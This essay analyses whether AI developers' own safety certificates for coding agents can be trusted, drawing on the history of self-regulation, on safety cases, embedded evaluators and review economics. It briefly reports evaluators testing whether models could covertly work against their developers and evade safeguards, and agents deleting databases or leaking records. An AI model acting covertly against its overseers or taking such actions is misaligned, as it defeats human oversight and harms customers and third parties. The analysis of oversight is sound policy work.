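In the invented coding-agent example, the company stands to gain $10 million from dropping human review and to lose $200 million in business if customers discover that the agent is unsafe. With a 15% chance that the agent is unsafe, the company keeps the review only if customers have more than a one-in-three chance of finding out about an unsafe agent. If they have a one-in-five chance, a regulator could get the same result with a fine of about $133 million on discovery. California can fine a developer at most $1 million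 per violation of its frontier AI law. Even if the law covered the merge setting, that fine would add only $30,000 to the company's expected loss.

### Enforced self-regulation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite designed a general scheme of this kind. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued that companies are often better than governments at finding their own violations but not necessarily more willing to stop them. His scheme would work as follows:

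1. The government makes each company write rules suited to its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. Citizens' groups can comment, and the legislature sets a minimum standard.
3. The company creates an internal inspection group to enforce the rules.
4. Government inspectors check that this group is independent and tough, partly by counting how many violators the company has disciplined.
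5. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
6. The state can punish the company for breaking the approved rules.

Braithwaite drew on interviews with over 200 senior executives. At one drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. A quality manager at another plant slipped understrength medicine into the samples to see whether his laboratory staff would report it. Government inspectors had no legal power to run such a test.

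Ayres and Braithwaite revised the scheme for their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which argues more broadly that regulators can rely on persuasion if they are able and willing to escalate to severe penalties.

Approval can be slow. According to figures Braithwaite cites for 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a nuclear construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an opponent had full standing. Such delays matter less for AI if the agency approves a developer's rules once and leaves individual models to the developer. But an agency that doesn't understand the technology may approve weak rules.

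American AI developers currently work under part of this scheme. They write their own safety frameworks, and California can fine the largest developers for violating theirs, but no agency has to approve the frameworks first. A developer that can be fined for breaking its promises, but can change them without permission, has some reason to promise less. It also has no general duty to tell a regulator when managers overrule the safety team. That is probably the most important omission if OpenAI's executives did dismiss internal warnings, as the New York Times reported.

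### Chemicals, air pollution and nuclear power

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no enforcement. Its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and in practice the association did not expel those that didn't.

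Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 US chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 and compared each one's toxic releases, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways. The facilities also reported their own releases.

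In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. In a companion paper, they found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. This may be because an accident damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe the pollution. If so, one would expect AI developers to do better at preventing their agents from deleting customers' databases than at preventing them from leaking the records of a clinic's patients.

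The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to study when those that promised to police themselves went on to comply better. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record to begin with.

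So regular inspections by a regulator seem to help, but a sudden threat may produce little more than a promise. The study can't fully separate the effect of inspections from whatever led regulators to inspect those places. Still, the finding is discouraging for AI, because developers made many of their promises in the months after embarrassing incidents and no US agency routinely inspects them.

The strongest example in favour comes from nuclear power. US reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It inspects each plant with teams that include engineers from other power companies, and presents its grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on interviews at the institute, the power companies and the government regulator, credits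 the institute with a large part in making the plants safer. The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

Peer pressure had limits even there. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote to the owner's board about the company's management, and the top executives left. Rees thought that the institute's influence depended on the commission's backing.

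Rees studied a single industry with nothing to compare it to, in years when government regulation was also getting tougher. The power companies mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The institute may well make reactors safer, but it keeps its plant reports confidential, so people who live near a reactor can't use its grade to judge how safe it is.

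### Safety cases

A developer can make its judgement easier to challenge by writing a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In the paper's illustration, the developer must show that its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer must also write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin.

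A company that sells a coding agent might claim that merging the agent's changes without review causes at most one extra serious fault per 10,000 changes. It would then have to define "serious" and explain why it measured faults over a single quiet month, and a reviewer could ask for data from a busier one. The company's argument could still be wrong, but it could not hide these choices as it could by simply calling the agent "ready".

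As long as no law requires a safety case, the developer picks the reviewer, normally pays for the review, can choose a different reviewer next time and can go ahead despite the reviewer's objections. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Most practitioners think they do, though many of them presumably write or review safety cases for a living. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to produce or review.

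Outsiders have already challenged documents of this kind. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A reader without METR's access could check the reasoning but not most of the facts.

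### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed them in his September essay and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator on 18 September and pays it directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so it seems not to meet that condition. Anthropic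 said at the launch that the exact workings were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, and they can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly that the redactions are excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

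METR has its own funding and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. David Sacks has nonetheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic also decides who gets the employee-level access it granted to six METR researchers. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

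OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with four organisations OpenAI had selected: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. Apollo, for example, is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire helps to debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an examiner.

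Many researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It seems fair to conclude, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does, that the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but doesn't satisfy Altman's pledge.

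No US statute requires either company to keep its evaluators, so each could let an arrangement lapse. METR has some protection, and much more than an unknown evaluator has, because the public would notice if a developer dropped it and because it now works inside two rival companies.

If METR concludes that a model is unsafe, it can tell the public, and Anthropic can still release the model. Publication raises the chance that customers find out, which might be enough to keep the coding-agent company honest. It does less when the people at risk aren't customers. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failure, and a duty to fix it. As of late November, Congress had not decided whether fixes would be mandatory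 after an audit, or who would license and pay the auditors, according to *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

### The proposed standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body, the government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

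An industry body can inspect more than a government does. Braithwaite reported that FINRA's predecessor inspected 45% of its member firms in 1968, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inspected 5.5% of the dealers that were not members in 1969. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and oversees its work.

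OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). News outlets had not reported a launch by early December.

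Without a government behind it, the body would depend on the companies it tests for both money and members. If it failed a model, the developer could release the model anyway, and the body could only announce the failure or expel the company. Some developers may never join. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. It also reports that in July the Treasury Secretary was considering an alternative, an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. That arrangement would resemble FINRA, or the nuclear institute and its commission. The companies' own version looks more like early Responsible Care, though publishing test results would improve on it.

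### The conditions

Outsiders can reasonably rely on a developer's certificate to the extent that these conditions hold:

1. The developer's staff can find most of the serious faults, and managers can't overrule their warnings without someone outside the company learning of it.
2. Someone other than the developer sets or approves the standard, and knows enough to reject a weak one.
3. Outside evaluators choose which evidence to look at, and have time to examine it before the decision.
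4. The developer can't punish an unwelcome finding by cutting off the evaluator's income or access.
5. A serious objection delays the loosening or forces a fix, or at least reaches the people who would bear the harm.
6. False certificates come to light often enough, and cost the developer enough when they do, to outweigh what it earns from loosening oversight.
7. That cost includes harm to people who aren't customers.

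## How an agent's commercial value depends on human oversight

The critics' first premise was that a developer gains by loosening oversight of its agents. It could gain because reviewers must be paid, their hours are limited, and some pricing schemes pass the customer's savings on to the developer.

### What review costs

Suppose one customer gives the invented coding agent 100 tasks a day. Each finished task is worth $40, costs $5 to run and takes an engineer 15 minutes to review, which costs $20 in wages. If engineers review every task, the company and its customer together clear $15 a task, or $1,500 a day. If engineers review only one task in ten, they clear $3,300 a day. The agent is no better than before, and the extra $1,800 is wages that the customer no longer spends on review.

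Reviewing 100 tasks takes 25 hours, so a customer with three reviewers can give the agent only about 100 tasks a day, however fast it is. If the same people check one task in ten, the agent can do 1,000 tasks a day and the surplus rises to $33,000. That assumes the customer has another 900 tasks worth $40 each, which is doubtful, since most customers presumably start with their most valuable work. But even if the extra tasks were worth only $20 each, the surplus would be $15,000. The limit on reviewers' time can therefore matter much more than their wages.

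How much a developer gains from reduced human oversight depends on how it charges. Suppose it charges per completed task, each task is worth $40 to the customer, and having an engineer review a task costs the customer $20. The customer would pay at most $20 per task if engineers review every task, but up to $38 if they review one in ten, because the average cost of review falls to $2 (ignoring failures for now). Some pricing directly rewards the developer when no person is involved. When Intercom launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation that Fin resolved and nothing for those that Fin passed to a human.

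Anthropic mostly charges by usage. Usage-based customers brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic charges these customers for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent waiting for approval uses none, so under usage pricing the developer earns more when the agent keeps working. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes says customers are having agents complete more steps, which uses more tokens per task and so brings Anthropic more money.

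With a flat subscription, by contrast, every extra hour of work adds to the developer's computing costs, and loosening oversight is profitable only if it wins or keeps customers. Even with usage pricing, the developer gains less than the added revenue, because the extra work also has computing costs. Computing and infrastructure costs equalled 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), although part of that went to developing models.

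### When the gain misleads

Suppose 0.5% of the unreviewed tasks cause a serious failure that a reviewer would have caught. With 90 unreviewed tasks a day, that is about one failure every two days. The company and its customer bear a fifth of the damage, and the rest is external harm, which falls on people such as the clinic's patients.

| Dollars per day | Full review | One in ten, $10,000 per failure | One in ten, $2,000 per failure |
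|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus before failures | 1,500 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Damage to company and customer | 0 | 900 | 180 |
| Left for company and customer | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,120 |
| External harm | 0 | 3,600 | 720 |
| Net for everyone | 1,500 | −1,200 | 2,400 |

If a failure does $10,000 of damage, the company and its customer still gain by loosening review, but society as a whole loses $1,200 a day. If the damage is $2,000, loosening review is right for everyone, and a rule requiring full review would waste $900 a day.

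More generally, let r be the cost of reviewing a task, p the chance that an unreviewed task fails, H the damage from a failure and s the share of it that the company and customer bear. They gain from skipping a review when r is greater than spH. Society gains when r is greater than pH. The stake therefore misleads them only when

$$\frac{r}{p} < H < \frac{r}{sp}$$

In the example, this gap runs from $4,000 to $20,000 in damage per failure. Below $4,000, everyone gains from loosening oversight. Above $20,000, the company and its customer would lose too much themselves, so they keep the review. If they bore only 5% of the damage, the upper limit would be $80,000, and if the law made them pay for all of it, the gap would disappear.

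The model assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they caught only a third, dropping most of the review would be right even at $10,000 per failure, as the developers argue about oversight that catches little. The model also treats the company and its customer as one party, although the company may collect most of the gain while the customer bears most of their combined losses. Finally, it counts review as a cost to society, which is fair only if the engineers would otherwise do equally useful work.

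Most of what agents do today probably falls below the lower limit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API and relied on Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% were judged irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Software work made up almost half of the sample, so this share could change as agents move into medicine and finance.

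Anthropic also warns investors of possible harm well beyond its customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if, among other things, AI systems operate with a high degree of autonomy. The first risk the prospectus lists is that Anthropic's models may take harmful actions "that no user or third party directed", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). For catastrophic harm, s is tiny because no company could pay for more than a small part of it.

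### How much oversight customers keep

Customers often loosen oversight without a push from the developer. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Approval requests are on by default, so these users had turned them off themselves. Some of the difference may be selection, since people who dislike working this way may give up before their 750th session. Anthropic reports that by summer 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

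The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, although this threshold then fell somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. This conclusion suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since it charges by usage and could sell more autonomy. But the trend would look much the same if users were becoming less careful. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more persuasive because they include a measure of success. From August to December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

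The best evidence that reviewers' time is a bottleneck comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers through almost 200,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers came to cover about 84%. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

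Over nine months, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Models improved and developers gained experience over the same months, so the increase can't be read simply as what Anthropic earned from lighter human review. By these figures, about 2.4 times as many pull requests received some human review as before, because the volume of pull requests grew faster than the reviewed share fell.

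Developers had to undo merged changes at the same rate as before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a change that slowly leaked a clinic's records might not show up in that rate for months. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors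 the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, but it had been only about 50% for them in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests co-written by a person and AI closed without any explicit review.

Reviewing an AI's code may also cost more than reviewing a person's, so skipping the review would save more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but at their company AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Teams can hand some of the work to AI reviewers, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that rising volume pushes them to do so. It found no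 sign that this solves the volume problem.

### Code written and software released

If human work limits what an agent can earn, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits, which are saved batches of changes, by 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50% and the number of software releases by only 30%.

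Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the later, human stages of the work. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. A simplified version of their model gives an idea of how little. Let A be the amount of code that AI supplies, H the human work that comes after it and Y the finished software:

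$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are invented. If A and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling the human work as well would double output. A developer in this position gains little by making its agent write more code, but could gain a lot by making the human work unnecessary.

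However, that human work includes testing, polishing and deciding what to build, and nobody has estimated how much of the bottleneck is review. The figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that such agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers didn't calculate an effect for them. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps. Some of the extra tasks that looser review allows are apparently worth far less than $40.

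### Selling agents that work alone

Developers now advertise the lack of approval requests as a feature. In its August post on auto mode, Anthropic said the mode made models such as Claude Opus 5 "more practical to leave running for hours". It gave the example of Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and have finished pull requests ready for review by morning. Nuro's engineers still review the code but no longer approve each step.

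The order of the rollout is hard to explain by revenue alone, though. Auto mode became the default first for subscribers, whose longer sessions use Anthropic's computing power without automatically earning it anything. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the automated check on each action. Customers who pay by usage through its API, where longer sessions earn money immediately, still had to turn the mode on. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too within about a month. Anthropic may also have gained less directly from the first stage, because subscribers who keep hitting a usage limit may buy a bigger plan.

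On 1 December, Amazon's cloud business released a preview of AWS Greenlight, which is meant to let companies trust agents with more decisions. A customer sets rules for its agents, and the service uses mathematical proofs to verify that the agents can't break them. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) writes that most businesses keep people in the loop, and that many users feel this "defeats the purpose of automation". He cites no survey, but Amazon evidently expects customers to pay for a way to avoid this oversight.

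### Reliability also sells

Greenlight supports the opposite argument equally well. Its customers pay for limits on what their agents can do because they have heard about agents that leaked customer data or deleted databases. These failures make buyers wary of every developer's agents, including those that have never failed. A developer that wants to sell agents that run with less supervision therefore has to make them more reliable, or at least make them look more reliable.

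Revenue can also grow very quickly while an agent asks for approval by default. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, all before auto mode became the default. The Indian Express reports that by September, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. This evidence is weaker because many users had loosened the default. By June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without approval.

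Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, during which auto mode became the default on the first plans. The blogger thezvi considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed the slowdown partly on models that users disliked and on strong competition from OpenAI. If he is right, the quality of the models affected that quarter's sales more than the change of default did. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs. A customer who has paid for a night of useless work by an agent has good reason to supervise it the next time.

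The premise seems right about the direction of the incentive. Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful, but these mostly concern the customer's losses and protect outsiders only incidentally.

### Measuring the incentive

Anthropic found that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but that doesn't measure what the company earns from the mode. The finding also compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't, and the most eager users probably switched first. Anthropic could make a better comparison using the staged rollout, by checking how usage, renewals and profit per account changed after 14 August on the plans where the default changed, relative to the plans where it hadn't yet. Randomly assigning new accounts to one default or the other would be better still, because the plans attract different customers. Only the developer can run that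 test, and an outsider would need its financial records to check the result.

Whether the gain is worthwhile also depends on how often unreviewed work fails, which someone has to estimate by reviewing a random sample. In the example, checking ten tasks a day would turn up one failure every 20 days on average. A 30-day month of checks would have a 22% chance of finding none, so the coding-agent company could honestly report a perfect month. A year of checks would find about 18 failures, enough for a rough estimate.

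External harm is much harder to measure. A customer's records show what the customer lost, but a clinic's patients may never learn where a leak of their records began. US states require companies to notify people whose personal records leak. These notices give some idea of how many people a breach affected, but they don't have to include whether an AI agent wrote the faulty code or whether anyone had reviewed it.

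## How a financial stake bends a safety judgement

An unsafe coding agent can pass its developer's safety review without anyone lying. The developer's staff read the evidence, choose the tests, decide what counts as a pass and report to their managers, and a stake in the launch can influence them at each step. Small effects compound across the steps. If an unsafe agent has a two-in-three chance of getting past each step, and the steps are independent, about 20% of unsafe agents get past all four. If the stake raises the chance at each step to 80%, about 41% do.

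### Reading the evidence

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 MBA students the same 27-page file on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge who read the same file had awarded, and earned money or course credit for a close guess. In the 26 pairs that went straight on to negotiate, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle even though delay cost both sides money.

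The students had a reason to guess accurately, so they were probably not bluffing. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the facts. An earlier experiment by the same group supports this, because students settled more often when they learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). They found a much smaller effect in the same direction, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous. The bias may well be real, but the original experiment is a poor guide to its size.

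In earlier experiments by Babcock and colleagues, warning people about the bias didn't help. Participants expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. But when the researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. A developer could copy this with little effort by having its staff write the best case against a launch before they decide on it.

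Bias can also persist when people have no reason to exaggerate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 people into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a company. The agents also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

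How the agents were paid made no significant difference to this bias. Agents on a flat fee showed it too, as did those in a second experiment of the same size where everyone got a flat fee. The first experiment split 56 agents among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. Still, a developer probably can't remove the bias just by paying its safety team a flat salary, since working for one side seems to be enough to cause it.

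Even psychological experts given the same case facts rate a criminal defendant as more dangerous if they think the prosecution hired them, according to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle. A developer's safety staff make a fairly similar judgement when they interpret an ambiguous test result.

### Choosing the tests and when to stop

With ten checks a day, the coding-agent company has a 22% chance of a month with no serious faults, despite its agent's 0.5% failure rate. If it keeps testing until it gets such a month, it has a 53% chance of getting one within three months and a 78% chance within six. It could then truthfully announce that a month of checks had found no serious faults. Over the full six months, the checks would find an average of nine faults in 1,800 tasks.

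Retesting is reasonable if the engineers have fixed the cause of a fault, because the older results then describe a different agent. But the company decides whether a fix was thorough enough to justify discarding those results, and it benefits from deciding that it was.

Scientists have the same problem. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, note that researchers who want accurate results also have a career incentive to find statistically significant ones, and can choose among many ways of running a study. They argue that people who repeat other scientists' studies have a similar conflict, because failed replications get more attention from journals. An outside auditor who builds a reputation on finding faults could likewise keep searching until one turns up.

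A developer can benefit from choosing the test even if it reports every result and its customers understand the test perfectly. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In a hypothetical group of 1,000 coding agents, 600 are safe and never fail seriously, while 400 are unsafe and do so on 0.5% of tasks. Customers will drop human review only if they are at least 80% sure that an agent is safe. Without a test they are 60% sure, so they all keep the review.

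The developers now agree on a test that an agent passes by completing a fixed number of tasks without a serious failure:

| Tasks in the test | Unsafe agents that pass | All agents that pass | Share of passes that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 603 | 99.6% |
| 196 | 150 | 750 | 80% |
| 100 | 242 | 842 | 71% |

The 100-task test is useless to the developers, because customers know that a pass leaves them only 71% sure that an agent is safe. The 1,000-task test is convincing but fails nearly all the unsafe agents. The developers do best with a 196-task test, which is just convincing enough and lets them sell 750 unsupervised agents instead of 603. The people whom unsafe agents might harm then face 150 of them instead of three, even though nobody has deceived the customers.

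More demanding customers would get a better test. If they insisted on being 95% sure, developers would do best with a test of just over 500 tasks, and about 30 unsafe agents would pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how the test works and that the tester commits to it in advance. When customers don't know how long a test was, a developer can gain even more, because customers may mistake a pass on 100 tasks for a pass on 1,000.

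### Setting the pass mark

A team can run a good test, record the results accurately and still change the pass mark. The coding-agent company might decide in advance to approve its agent if 1,000 reviewed tasks contain at most two serious faults. It finds four, but someone points out that no data leaked in two of the cases. The team agrees that those two faults weren't serious, and the agent passes. Excusing two faults in effect raises the limit to four, which increases the chance of passing an agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks from about 12% to about 44%.

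The team may sincerely believe that the new standard is better. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people how much to pay someone for ten hours of work if another person had received $25 for seven. Participants said $35.24 on average when they imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that the other person had. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71 and equal total pay $25. Both standards are defensible, and people leaned towards the one that suited them.

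Moore and colleagues found something similar among professionals. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine later withdrew their answers. Auditors who imagined working for the company under audit approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. If the employer made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. When the auditors worked out their own figures for the accounts, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

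This experiment is modest evidence, because its cases had no clear right answers and so we can't tell which approvals were mistakes. But the effect may be larger in real audits, since these auditors had no real client to please and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". There is some field evidence on real audits from finance.

If a company relaxes its safety limits after failures but never tightens them after easy passes, its financial stake is a likelier explanation than learning from the results. A company that revises a limit isn't necessarily biased, because limits chosen before anyone has data are often wrong.

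### What reaches the person who decides

Several people usually summarise a test result before it reaches the executive who approves a launch. An engineer's report might describe twelve worrying incidents, her manager's slides might mention the worst three, and the executive might read only that there are "no blocking issues". Each summary has to leave something out, and each author can reasonably say that the details were available.

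When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. The managers who relied on the lower figure were also under pressure to keep the shuttle flying, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone filtered out the engineers' view.

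Even a safety team that reports directly to the executives may have trouble conveying what it knows. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what an expert can convey through statements that are free to make and impossible to check. They found that such statements carry less information the further the expert's interests diverge from the listener's.

For example, a safety team might know how much freedom an agent should have on a scale from 0 to 100, while the executives choose the level. The team is more cautious and wants a level five points lower than the executives would choose with the same information. If the executives believed every number, the team would report five points too low. The executives would learn to add the five points back, the team would then subtract more, and eventually the executives could learn nothing from exact numbers. Broad grades such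 as "low" and "high" can still be informative, because reporting the wrong grade would move the executives' choice further than the team wants.

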